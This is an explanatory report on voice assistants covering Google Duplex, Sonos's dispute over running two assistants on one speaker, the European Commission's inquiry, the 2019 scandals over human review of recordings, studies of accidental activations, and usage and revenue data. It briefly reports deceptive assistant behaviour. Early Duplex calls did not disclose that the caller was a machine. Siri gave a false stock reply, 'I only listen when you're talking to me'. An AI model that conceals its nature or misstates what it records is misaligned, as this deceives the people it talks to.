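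The announcement was vague about whether Duplex would disclose that it was a machine. Google wrote that it wanted to be clear about the intent of the call and would experiment with the right approach over the coming months. Many people who heard the recordings thought Google's approach was already wrong. In a tweet reported by MIT Technology Review, Zeynep Tufekci, a writer and researcher at Harvard, said the demonstration showed Silicon Valley to be "ethically lost". Within three days of the announcement, Google had promised a feature "with disclosure built-in" and called the recordings an early technology demo, according to The Irish News' *Google’s AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human* (2018). The NZ Herald pointed out that Google had not yet shown the system working live.

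Google kept its promise in the tests that followed, which David Pogue described in Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* (August 2018). The caller now introduced itself as the Google Assistant and mentioned that the call was automated. Google also tried a plainly artificial voice, but many people hung up, so it kept the human-sounding one with its hesitations. At that stage the system handed one call in five to a human operator.

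Nine months later, after Google had offered the feature on many more phones, New York Times reporters tested it for several days and described the results in *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). They tried more than a dozen restaurants and secured four bookings, but people had made three of the calls. One of these callers, a call-centre worker with an Irish accent, laughed and denied being a robot while booking a table at a Thai restaurant in Albany, California. The one automated call went well. When the manager unexpectedly asked whether there would be any children, the software replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure.

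Google told the newspaper that people started about 25 per cent of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15 per cent of the rest. Software therefore handled about 64 per cent of calls (0.75 × 0.85) from beginning to end. This was consistent with what Leviathan and Matias had written in 2018, that the system completed most of its tasks without human involvement. They had also mentioned the operators. Google had given a stronger impression of automation by playing the recordings without mentioning human help.

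The New York Times reporters' results look worse than Google's figures, since people placed the calls for three of their four bookings, but four bookings are too few to settle the matter. If people placed a quarter of all calls and the bookings were independent, three or more human callers out of four would come up about one time in twenty. The bookings were not independent, because two of the three were at the same Tibetan restaurant. Google said that it may have used a person there because it had no sign that the restaurant took reservations. When the reporters booked there again the next day, a person called again, even though the first booking had succeeded. Google's other reasons for using people included the possibility that the customer was a spammer. The reporters suspected that Google might also be using human callers to produce training data.

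Duplex was a real advance in conversation, but it had a narrow use. It was useful only for restaurants that took reservations solely by phone, and some of those refused small parties. Google drew attention with Duplex in May 2018, a year before most users could try it. By the time they could, Google could no longer present it as fully automatic, but Duplex had already made Google's Assistant look well ahead of Alexa and Siri.

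### Two assistants on one speaker

Concurrency means having two companies' assistants active on one device at the same time. A user could then say "Alexa" to order washing powder and "Hey Google" to ask how to remove a stain, without changing any settings. Each assistant has its own wake word, so in principle the speaker only needs to listen for both and send the recording to the right company.

Sonos developed a feature that let customers use more than one voice assistant on a speaker without choosing a default, and considered it an important part of its product. Sonos told Congress in written answers in March 2020 that Amazon and Google had both felt threatened by the feature and tried to suppress it, and that Google still opposed it. Sonos CEO Patrick Spence had testified that January that Google insisted Sonos remove the feature if it wanted Google Assistant on its speakers, according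 to *Sonos Tells Congress How Amazon and Google Unfairly Pressure Smaller Companies*. Sonos gave in, so its customers had to choose one assistant as the default. Changing the default took several manual steps, so few were likely to do it.

A speaker with one assistant sends every request to that assistant's company, including those a rival would handle better, while a speaker with two makes the companies compete for each request. The companies that run assistants told the European Commission that exclusive access to particular devices or services was the third most important factor in winning users, ahead of price.

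In January 2020, Google publicly responded to Sonos's new patent lawsuit by disputing the claims and saying it was disappointed that Sonos had sued instead of continuing to negotiate in good faith. Google may also have had good reasons to object to running two assistants on one speaker, since people could be confused about which company was recording them. Amazon later published a design guide for devices with several assistants, which suggests the problems were real. Google's opposition still fits its interest in keeping customers to itself.

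Evidence from other manufacturers partly supports Sonos. Most devices in the European Commission's survey had only one assistant built in. A few had two of Alexa, Google Assistant and Bixby, but the owner had to switch between them in the settings, and reportedly none let people use both at once. Some manufacturers that wanted to offer two assistants made a separate product line for each. The Commission also received reports that leading companies had tried to secure exclusivity or prevent concurrent use, but its staff did not name the companies.

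Two assistants could run at the same time when the second was no threat to the first. Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company, sold a speaker with both Alexa and its own assistant, Magenta, which spoke only German and mainly served the company's own products. The Commission's staff noted that people could use such a pair at the same time in some cases.

Amazon changed its position in September 2019, when it launched the Voice Interoperability Initiative. Members committed to letting customers use several assistants on one device, each with its own wake word. Microsoft and Sonos were among the first to join, and the initiative had about 80 members by the time the Commission finished its inquiry. Google, Apple and Samsung did not join at launch. Without Google and Apple, the initiative could not put Alexa on equal footing with the assistants already on people's phones, or let people talk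 to Google Assistant and Alexa on the same speaker.

Bezos's support before Congress for the idea that any device should accept any assistant was consistent with Amazon's interests. The company with the most customers usually gains the least from compatibility, and Amazon had by far the most speakers in American homes. But it was weak on phones, because Google and Apple controlled the software on nearly every smartphone and included their own assistants. A compatibility rule would have helped Amazon on phones, the larger market, and hurt it somewhat in speakers.

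The same rivals cooperated when compatibility helped all of them. In December 2019 Amazon, Apple and Google joined an industry alliance to develop a royalty-free standard for connecting smart-home products, later named Matter. A lamp that works with every assistant makes each one more useful and takes no customers from any of them, whereas a second assistant on the same speaker would have taken some requests from the first.

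### What partners had to reveal

A manufacturer that wanted Alexa or Google Assistant in its product had to get the product tested and approved by the assistant's owner. Sonos told Congress that Google demanded its product plans more than a year ahead, although this certification needed only a few months. Such plans could reveal Sonos's suppliers and how it intended to sell a product. Sonos also complained that the tests were vague and could change at any time, which let Google delay or reject a product for almost any reason. Amazon asked for plans less far ahead, but it also sold Sonos speakers in its shop and could learn about the company that way.

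Google and Amazon also made speakers, so Sonos was giving its plans to competitors. Sonos alleged that Google had released products using technology Sonos had shared with it as a partner. In January 2022 the United States International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, found that Google had infringed five Sonos patents. The ruling supports Sonos's claim that Google used its inventions, but it does not establish that Google learned of them through certification.

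Smaller companies faced similar demands and had less power to resist them. Manufacturers told the European Commission that they generally could not negotiate the terms or realistically refuse them. Each assistant had its own technical requirements and certification, so a company supporting both Alexa and Google Assistant did much of the work twice. Some companies had to change a product's hardware during development. Updates to an assistant could break a working connection, and manufacturers often learned of the updates late.

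Many companies also reported that assistant owners gave outside products fewer functions than they gave their own. Several developers told the House Judiciary Committee's staff that they could not get users' unprocessed commands. A developer who has only the assistant's interpretation of a command cannot build better software for interpreting it. These restrictions therefore most directly blocked a more capable assistant from another company on the same speaker.

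Some participants in the Commission's public consultation defended certification, arguing that common terms and tests protected quality, security and consumers' trust. The Commission accepted that a platform with many developers benefits from such rules, but thought that some of them might be disproportionate for smaller companies. Another participant predicted that platform owners would eventually stop favouring their own services, because customers prefer a platform with plenty of outside products. Most companies in the inquiry did not report seeing this.

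### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission opened its inquiry in July 2020 and sent questionnaires to companies across the European Union. More than 200 answered, including 87 makers of smart-home devices, 72 providers of services such as music and shopping, 29 makers of watches and other wearables, and 13 providers of assistants. The Commission published preliminary findings in June 2021, received 26 comments on them, and issued its *Final report* (2022) in January 2022.

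Most of the companies did not expect anyone to launch a new general-purpose assistant, one with as wide a range of uses as Alexa or Siri, in the near future. They considered the cost of developing and running one "almost prohibitively high". Of the companies that ran assistants themselves, 80 per cent named the cost of technology as a barrier to entry, 50 per cent named competitive pressure and 30 per cent named a lack of data. These percentages are all multiples of ten, so probably only about ten companies answered. Even so, more of them named cost than a lack of data, which the House staff had considered so important.

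A company launching a new assistant would have had to pay for more than the software. It would have needed cloud computing, which Amazon and Google owned and most others had to rent, and connections to phones and thousands of appliances. It would also have needed a way into people's homes, where it would have competed with speakers that Amazon and Google were selling below cost. Speaker makers told the Commission that companies with their own assistant charged much less for a speaker than manufacturers without one.

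The Commission's staff acknowledged limits in their evidence. They chose the companies by desk research and did not aim for a representative sample. Most respondents were large, and fewer than one in ten had under 50 employees. Start-ups that gave up because of the costs would not have received a questionnaire, so the inquiry may understate the barriers. But many respondents bought from Amazon and Google or competed with them, so they had reason to complain.

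The companies behind the leading assistants denied that they controlled an essential technology. Owners of products others called "must-have" generally said their patents and other rights did not stop anyone from developing something comparable. Amazon expected newcomers to build specialised assistants, since people might want to talk to particular services. Specialised assistants existed, but Orange's worked only in French and Deutsche Telekom's only in German, and few companies in the inquiry planned to launch one.

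The Commission did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It said it might open individual cases later and that its findings would contribute to the debate on the Digital Markets Act, a proposed law to restrain the largest online platforms.

### Did anyone achieve lasting dominance?

Sonos warned Congress in 2020 that without intervention the smart speaker market could become a monopoly or a "stagnant duopoly". The House Judiciary Committee's staff reported early signs of concentration and gave reasons to expect it to last. More users attracted more compatible products, which attracted more users. An assistant also learned its owner's habits, so switching to another would become harder. The staff cited a forecast that 75 per cent of American homes would have smart speakers by 2025, up from 35 per cent.

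Spence told Congress that Amazon and Google together held roughly 85 per cent of the American smart speaker market, and the House staff cited an estimate for January 2019 with the same total. *Google's Duplex could make Assistant the most lifelike AI yet*, a press article from June 2018, reported the research firm CIRP's figures of 69 per cent for Amazon and 31 per cent for Google, which left nothing for anyone else. The estimates differ, but the market was clearly concentrated. The companies in the Commission's inquiry were also right that nobody was about to launch a voice assistant comparable to Alexa.

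The companies' prediction covered only assistants like those they knew. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the Commission's final report. People could use it through a web browser, so it did not need microphones, speakers, certification or agreements with lamp makers. The technology was still expensive, and OpenAI paid for it, but most of the other barriers the companies had listed applied only to smart speakers. Sonos had expected the next challenge to the large companies' dominance to come from smart speakers, but it came from a chatbot.

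Amazon and Google sold most smart speakers, but this did not give them control over how people reached the internet, because people did most of their searching and shopping elsewhere. Both companies had told the European Commission this, and although the argument served their interests, it was correct. The Digital Markets Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022, covered virtual assistants, but none were among the first 22 services that the Commission subjected to its strictest rules in September 2023.

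The fears were better founded for companies that depended on Amazon and Google to make their own speakers useful. Sonos bought Snips, a French maker of voice software, in 2019, and in June 2022 it released its own assistant, which mainly controlled music. Owners could use it alongside Alexa but not Google Assistant.

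## What privacy harms did the assistants cause, and did competition make them worse?

Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook all paid people to listen to users' recordings, and none clearly told users this until 2019. Some recordings came from accidental activations, so reviewers heard medical appointments, arguments and people having sex. Competition probably gave the companies a reason not to disclose the reviews, but it is a weaker explanation for why they reviewed recordings, since they also did so for products outside the voice assistant race.

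### Why people had to listen

Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts. It cannot write those transcripts itself, because the training has to remove its errors. If someone asks for a street whose name is new to the software, a person who knows the name has to type it.

The Belgian public broadcaster VRT spoke to people who reviewed recordings for a Google subcontractor. According to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, software wrote a first transcript, and the reviewer corrected it, noted whether the speaker was a woman, a man or a child, and wrote out every cough. When reviewers could not spell a name, they looked it up on Google or Facebook, and often found out who was speaking. Google gave a narrower account in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*. It said it told reviewers to transcribe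 only speech directed at Google and to leave out background conversations.

Apple's reviewers mostly measured how well Siri was working, which Apple called grading. According to Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), they checked whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether Siri had transcribed the request correctly and whether its answer was appropriate. The first check required a person to listen to recordings that the phone should never have made.

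Google said that reviewers heard about 0.2 per cent of recordings. Apple first said less than 1 per cent, and later less than 0.2 per cent. Even these small shares could include recordings from most owners. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) found a median of 1,850 recordings per owner, among people who had typically had their speaker for 14 months. At 0.2 per cent, reviewers would have heard about four recordings from an owner with that many.

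A former contractor said Apple's reviewers had to get through more than 1,000 recordings a shift, according to IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*. An eight-hour shift would leave less than half a minute for each.

### What the public learned in 2019

The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published an account by a former reviewer of Cortana recordings in May 2018, according to a forum post titled *Microsoft contractors are listening to select Skype calls and Cortana recordings*. Microsoft did not mention reviewers in its privacy policy until 15 months later.

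The scandal began on 10 April 2019, when Bloomberg reported that thousands of people listened to Alexa recordings. Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* says these reviewers worked in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* (Drozdiak and Turner, 2019) says some could see a customer's first name and location. Some had access to home addresses until Amazon restricted it, according to MacRumors. Bloomberg also reported in April that Google and Apple used similar reviewers, so both companies had about three months' warning before reporters examined their programmes closely.

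In July a Google reviewer, prompted by the Amazon story, let VRT NWS hear more than a thousand Dutch-language recordings. The journalists used addresses mentioned in the recordings to find some of the speakers and played the recordings to them. One couple recognised their son and grandchild. Google had removed names from the recordings, but this did little to protect people who had said where they lived. One reviewer had transcribed a woman in obvious distress and said there were no clear guidelines on what to do about it. Google first responded publicly by saying that the reviewer who shared the recordings had broken its security rules and that it would take action.

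The Guardian published a contractor's account of Siri later that month. The contractor had heard doctors with patients, apparent drug deals and couples having sex, mostly because of accidental activations on the Apple Watch and the HomePod. The sound of a zip often triggered Siri. The recordings came with the user's location, contact details and app data, but no name. Apple encouraged reviewers to report accidental activations as a technical problem but gave them no procedure for sensitive recordings. The contractor especially objected to Siri's false stock reply to people who asked whether it was always listening: "I only listen when you're talking to me."

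In August Motherboard obtained recordings that Microsoft's contractors had transcribed. Some were Cortana commands, including full addresses. Others came from Skype's translation feature, where couples talked intimately and people discussed their weight and relationships. Some of the contractors worked from home. Two weeks later, *Microsoft Listened to Xbox Players, Including Children, Contractors Say* (Morris, 2019) reported former contractors' accounts of listening to people who used the Kinect, a microphone and camera accessory for the Xbox games console. *Facebook Stops Recording Users' Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns* (Frier, 2019) revealed that Facebook paid hundreds of contractors to transcribe audio without telling them where it came from. Facebook said that it came from people who had asked its Messenger app to transcribe their voice chats.

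The harm documented in these reports was that strangers heard private conversations and could often work out whose they were. The Google leak also showed how easily recordings could get out, since one reviewer gave a broadcaster access to a thousand of them. None of the reports described a reviewer using a recording against the person in it.

### Pausing, opting out and opting in

The companies changed their practices within weeks, but the changes were less alike than they sounded. A pause temporarily stops review for everyone, but the company keeps the recordings it already has. With an opt-out, review continues for everyone who does not find and change the setting. With an opt-in, the company reviews recordings only from people who have agreed.

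| Company | Main disclosure | First change | Later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 2019 | Opt-out, 2 August 2019 | Opt-out |
| Google | July 2019 | Pause, July 2019 | Opt-in, announced September 2019 |
| Apple | July 2019 | Pause, about a week later | Opt-in, with Apple employees as the only reviewers, announced August 2019 |
| Microsoft | August 2019 | Changed its privacy policy but did not pause | Stopped storing voice clips on 30 October 2020, then opt-in |
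| Facebook | August 2019 | Pause, early August 2019 | Said it would no longer transcribe users' audio |

Amazon added its opt-out nearly four months after Bloomberg's report, in the same week that Apple paused human review of recordings. The timing suggests that Amazon responded more to the wider scandal than to the report about its own practices. Facebook said it had stopped because of the scrutiny of other companies. Microsoft's response was the weakest. It edited its privacy policy to say that people might listen and continued the practice, according to Fortune's *Microsoft Will Continue Letting Workers Listen to Skype, Cortana Recordings* (2019).

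Google said in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that it had immediately stopped review worldwide, but MacRumors reported that it stopped only in the European Union, on 10 July, when a German regulator began investigating.

Google's opt-in was also less clear than Apple's. Google promised in September not to review anyone's audio until that person had reconfirmed a setting called Voice & Audio Activity. But on the morning of the announcement the setting was still on by default, and people who tried to turn it off saw a warning that Google might not understand them when they said "Hey Google", according to MarTech's *Google sorry about audio review scandal, details privacy changes for Assistant* (2019).

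An opt-in can also mean that reviewers hear more recordings from the people who accept it. Voicebot, a news site about voice technology, explained why in *Google Apologizes for Sparking Voice Assistant Privacy Concerns, Announces Policy Changes* (2019). If only a fifth of users agree and Google still wants reviewers to hear 0.2 per cent of all recordings, reviewers will have to hear 1 per cent of the recordings from users who agreed.

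Hamburg's data protection authority doubted that Amazon's opt-out was enough to make human review lawful. A spokesman told Drozdiak and Turner that some sensitive data requires a person's unambiguous consent, and that even someone who knew about the setting could not decide what the device recorded. An opt-in has a similar problem, because the owner agrees on behalf of everyone else in the room. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, the main speaker in 37 per cent of recordings was another household member or a guest.

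### How often speakers recorded by mistake

Of the thousand or so recordings that VRT NWS heard, 153 (about 15 per cent) were conversations in which nobody had said "Okay Google". The sample may overstate the problem, because Google sent reviewers commands that were difficult for its software. Malkin and colleagues got a similar result from ordinary recordings. Owners in their survey judged about 11 per cent of the recordings they heard to be unintentional, even though the researchers had first removed those that Amazon or Google had marked as mistakes.

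The most careful measurements come from Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*. They put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each speaker's indicator light to record when it came on. They played 13 days of television series, news broadcasts and speech recordings, and played everything twice. Whenever a speaker lit up, they replayed the passage ten times to confirm the result, and two people checked that nobody in it had said the wake word or a related one.

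| Wake word | Accidental activations in 13 days of audio | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 15.2 |
| Alexa | 99 | 7.6 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 77 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 57 | 4.4 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 3.3 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 16 | 1.2 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 0.6 |

Most of the false activations came from sounds similar to the wake words. "A lesson" set off Alexa, "OK, cool" set off Google's speaker and "a city" set off Siri. A car horn in an episode of *The Simpsons* also set off Alexa. About three quarters of the activations on Amazon's and Google's speakers recurred in at least four of the ten replays, so most were consistent errors that engineers could have found and corrected.

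Few homes have someone talking a metre from the speaker all day, so these rates are higher than an ordinary owner would see. The companies' servers also checked for the wake word again, which ended many of the activations quickly. They rejected about half of the mistakes for most wake words, and all but 8 of the 197 for Cortana. The Echo still uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound before Amazon's servers rejected an activation, and it could upload ten seconds or more if they failed to reject it.

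Schönherr and colleagues also examined the software on an Echo. Its wake-word detector scored each sound from 0 to 1 and started recording above 0.57. Amazon lowered the threshold to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or in a call, presumably accepting more accidental activations so that people could interrupt it.

The same work partly reassured people who feared that speakers recorded everything. The Echo sent sound to Amazon only while its light was on, and the other speakers except Xiaomi's behaved the same way. Xiaomi's seemed to upload sounds that narrowly failed the test, without turning on its light.

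### What owners knew

Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February 2019, two months before Bloomberg's report. They wrote a browser extension that retrieved each participant's recordings from Amazon or Google and played up to five, chosen at random, for the participant to judge.

Only 48 per cent knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely, while 41 per cent thought the companies kept them temporarily and 4 per cent thought the companies kept nothing. Fifty-six per cent did not know that they could look through their recordings online, and only about 8 per cent had ever deleted one. These figures suggest that few people would have found an app setting for opting out of human review.

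Participants were not especially worried. About 72 per cent had never had a privacy concern about their speaker, and they would have deleted only a quarter of the recordings they heard. But they objected more to human reviewers than to software. For 31 per cent of the recordings, they found it unacceptable for a company employee to check the quality, compared with 15 per cent for a computer program. For 47 per cent, they found it unacceptable for the company to keep the recording forever.

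The survey probably understates how much people cared, because it left out people who had refused to buy a speaker or were unwilling to install the researchers' software. And owners who thought the recordings were soon deleted had not agreed to what the companies were doing, even if the recordings didn't worry them.

Some owners took cruder precautions than changing the settings. In the American survey, 19 per cent had taken some precaution, most often turning off the microphone or unplugging the speaker. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 Saudi owners, who described doing the same things years after the scandal. Some also avoided speaking near the device.

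### Children, regulators and courts

At least 7 per cent of the recordings in the American survey were of children. Several participants who were calm about their own recordings changed their minds when they heard a child's. One wrote of "having a reaction" to learning that a company had stored a granddaughter's voice.

The most important American case concerned children's recordings. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all the data when parents asked. American law lets companies keep data about children under 13 only as long as they reasonably need it. The FTC pointed out that children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable for training Alexa. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, less than half an hour's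 worth of its 2022 sales. According to Bloomberg Government's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023), the FTC also revealed in its complaint that about 30,000 Amazon workers had access to Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, far more than the thousands whose job was to review them.

Users filed a class action over the Siri disclosures within weeks of the Guardian's report. At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million, about nine hours of its profit, to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. American owners could claim up to $20 for each device bought between September 2014 and December 2024, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a similar case over accidental activations of Google Assistant, also without admitting wrongdoing.

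Legislators did less. In July 2019 Congressman Seth Moulton introduced a bill that would have let the FTC fine companies up to $40,000 per violation if their assistants or doorbells recorded people who had not activated them, but Congress did not pass it. European regulators could already fine a company up to 4 per cent of its annual revenue, and Google's pause shows that their investigations could have an effect long before any fine.

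### Does racing erode safeguards?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, puts the worry about competition into a mathematical model in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e, the enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

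Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives the rival an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the rival accepts defeat, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and a leader that wants to stay ahead can afford a safety level of at most

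s = Δ / e

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader can choose only 0.25. In the model, close races between rivals who hate to lose are the most dangerous, and adding teams can also increase the danger.

Human review fits part of the model. Asking permission would have given the companies fewer recordings, and they were already short of labelled ones. But in the model a careless winner suffers from the disaster along with everyone else, whereas human review harmed users and did the companies little harm unless somebody found out. The companies would therefore have had less reason to be careful than the teams in the model even without a race.

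Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why competition does not always have this effect. Markets can reward responsible companies if customers care how companies behave, can tell which ones are responsible and can act on the difference. The law can strengthen this incentive by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Where these conditions fail, companies might all prefer that everyone behave responsibly, but none wants to bear the cost alone.

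Before April 2019, customers could not compare the companies on human review, because nobody outside the companies could see who was listening. Someone choosing between an Echo and a Google Home could check the price, the sound and the number of skills, but not the number of reviewers. When Microsoft later introduced its opt-in, it said that no human reviewers listened to audio from the speech features in its products for businesses. Businesses employ people to read contracts and can refuse to sign them, so this hints that customers get more privacy when they have more bargaining power.

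The race for the home probably does not explain why all five companies secretly paid people to listen to recordings. Companies also did this for Skype's translator, Facebook's Messenger and the Kinect, which were not part of that race. All these products used the same kind of software, which needed the same kind of labelled recordings. Accidental activations also varied widely between close rivals. Amazon and Google fought the closest contest in the industry, yet Alexa activated by mistake six times as often as Google's speaker in the soundproof chamber, so competition evidently left each company a good deal of freedom to choose its wake word and its threshold.

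The companies had a technical need to listen to recordings, but that does not explain why they failed to tell people. Microsoft added a disclosure to its privacy policy only a week after Motherboard's report. The technology also did not require recordings from people who had not agreed. Google now says it trains most of its speech models on samples that people have explicitly consented to give, and that it also uses methods such as federated learning, in which a device trains a model locally and sends back only the changes to it.

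Competition could plausibly explain the silence. The first company to announce that strangers might hear its customers would have looked worse than rivals that did the same thing and said nothing. But a monopolist would also have had reason to hide a practice that would put customers off. A message showing that a manager decided against disclosure because of a rival would support the competitive explanation, though the Google messages that House staff published were about prices and shops.

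The rules for outside developers are somewhat better evidence that competition weakened privacy protections. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Policies for Voice Assistant Applications* (Liao, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) found a privacy policy for 89 per cent of the 2,201 Google voice apps it covered, but for only 28 per cent of 64,720 Alexa skills. Google required a policy for every app, while Amazon required one only for skills that collected personal information. Amazon's rule was defensible, since a skill that tells jokes may collect nothing, but it also made skills easier to add at a time when Amazon advertised how many it had. Some skills broke even this looser rule, and the policy for a children's tooth-brushing song consisted only of the words "Privacy Policy".

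### Apple's privacy advertising

Apple used privacy to sell its products, but this did not make it more careful than its rivals, because customers had no way to check whether its advertising was true. In January 2019 it put up a billboard at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas that read "what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone", while its contractors were listening to Siri recordings. Amazon and Google let users opt out of some uses of their recordings, but Apple's users could only turn Siri off.

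The billboard mattered more after the Guardian's report because people could hold Apple to its promise. Apple apologised on 28 August and adopted the strictest policy of the three main assistant companies, under which it would keep no audio by default and let only its own employees listen to volunteers' recordings. *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default* (Reisinger, 2019) described this as turning a controversy into a marketing moment. A market that rewards responsible conduct is supposed to work roughly this way. Google announced its own opt-in less than four weeks later, but regulators were also investigating Google, so Apple's policy may not have prompted the change.

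Amazon, which sold the most speakers, kept its opt-out. It later let customers have their recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months, and on a few Echo models it let them have requests processed on the device without sending the audio to Amazon. In March 2025 it told those customers by email that it was withdrawing on-device processing because the new Alexa features it was building on language models needed the processing power of its data centres. Customers could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but every request would now go to its servers. Amazon removed this safeguard to try to catch up with the companies that made chatbots, though probably few people had used it.

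## Why did heavy use bring in so little revenue?

Most of what people asked their speakers to do gave Amazon and Google nothing to sell. By Alexa's fourth year, its users were making a billion requests a week, but most were "trivial commands to play music or ask about the weather", according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Alexa Is a 'Colossal Failure,' On Pace To Lose $10 Billion*. A former senior employee told the Wall Street Journal, in the investigation that Kanebridge News republished, that staff worried they had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer".

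### What people asked for

Owners of Amazon's and Google's speakers can download a list of their past requests, so researchers have not had to rely on people's memories. Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan, working with researchers at Yahoo and Mozilla, collected these logs from 170 owners. The 82 Alexa owners supplied 193,665 commands from May 2015 to August 2017, and the 88 Google Home owners supplied 65,499 from a shorter period ending in July 2017. On days when they used the speaker, Alexa owners gave it an average of 18 commands and Google Home owners gave it 23. The median for Google Home was only 10, so some very active households raised the average.

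The three largest categories of commands on both Alexa and Google Home were music, searches, and control of lights and other appliances. Home control made up about 17 per cent of commands on Alexa and 10 per cent on Google Home. Requests the speaker failed to process, or conversation recorded as a command by mistake, made up 17 per cent of log entries on Google Home and 11 per cent on Alexa, though the two companies record errors differently.

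Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*, studied a larger and later set of logs. They paid 173 Google Assistant users, nearly all in the United States and Britain, to upload their histories for 2021 to 2023. Of the 627,978 entries, about 393,000 were spoken requests. A program sorted the requests by type, and each type's share was close to what Frank Bentley and colleagues published in 2018 from the same Google Home logs that Ammari used.

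| Type of request | Google Home, 2016–2017 | Google Assistant, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Music and other audio | 40% | 40.2% |
| Lights and other appliances | about 10% | 26.5% |
| Weather | 6% | 5.4% |
| Alarms and timers | 6% | 5.6% |

The earlier figures are uncertain because they depend a good deal on how researchers sort borderline requests. Working from the same commands, Bentley's team put audio at 40 per cent, while Ammari's team ranked searches first. The figure for home control in that column is Ammari's.

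The only large change in the table is that people controlled more appliances by voice, though this may be partly because the two groups of users were different people. Home control is useful, but Google and Amazon earned nothing when someone switched off a lamp by voice, and the lamp's maker had already been paid.

Most sessions were very short. In the logs that Trippas and colleagues collected, 55 per cent of sessions consisted of a single entry, and the others lasted 37 seconds on average. Fewer than 2 per cent of sessions included an answer taken from a web page, so Google had few such searches to lose to Amazon's speaker.

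When YouGov polled Americans on what they used digital assistants for, 59 per cent named the weather, 51 per cent music, 47 per cent quick answers and 40 per cent timers or alarms. Only 14 per cent named shopping, and 9 per cent named launching other companies' services.

About 85 per cent of the users in the 2021–2023 logs said they were at least slightly satisfied with the assistants. For *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, Long and Chilton (2023) interviewed 15 owners, who tended to regard their own uses as trivial, but Long and Chilton disagreed. A speaker works better than a phone for setting a timer with flour-covered hands or hearing the forecast while getting dressed. But a person can depend on a kitchen timer every day and never have a reason to spend money while using it.

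### Owners who stopped

Anand (2021) reported in *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?*, citing internal Amazon documents, that in some years 15 to 25 per cent of new Alexa users were no longer active in their second week. Amazon replied that the vast majority were still active a month after registering their device, according to Business Insider's *Amazon is reportedly spending billions of dollars to try to keep people* (2021). Both statements can be true, since 75 to 85 per cent is a large majority.

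A different figure from the same documents probably mattered more for revenue. New users discovered half the features they would ever use within three hours, according to Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest as Smart Speaker Sales* (2021). Amazon said the figure came from 2016 research and was no longer accurate. If it was even roughly right, most owners formed their habits on the first day, but Amazon's plan required them to move on from timers to purchases later. Amazon tried to encourage this by having Alexa suggest other things to try after a request.

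Long and Chilton traced owners' loss of interest to four problems. Talking to the speaker was often slow because it misheard people or said too much. It could not handle complicated tasks. Owners had no easy way to find out what else it could do. Its human name and voice also disappointed them by leading them to expect something much more intelligent than a program that matches commands.

Among Americans who used no assistant, 42 per cent told YouGov they saw no need for one, and 19 per cent gave privacy as the reason. Amazon's planners also listed privacy among the main obstacles to growth.

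By 2020 Amazon could not count on selling many more speakers either. It estimated internally that growth in the smart speaker market had fallen to 1.2 per cent a year and would stay near that rate for several years, though it publicly denied that Alexa's growth was slowing. Its 2018 projections had assumed a loss of $5 on each device in 2021 and a first profit, of $2 a device, in 2028, fourteen years after the Echo's launch.

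### Shopping by voice

Shopping was the source of income Amazon was best placed to exploit. *Sales Policies for a Virtual Assistant* (Ba, Mendelson and Zhu, 2020) cites hopeful figures from the time. More than 60 per cent of marketers were optimistic about voice commerce, and 11 per cent were pessimistic. Forrester, a research firm, expected the share of American households with a voice assistant device to rise from 32 per cent in 2019 to 51 per cent by 2022. In a survey by the software company Adobe, 20 per cent of consumers said they already shopped with smart speakers, and 44 per cent said they would buy more if more brands were available.

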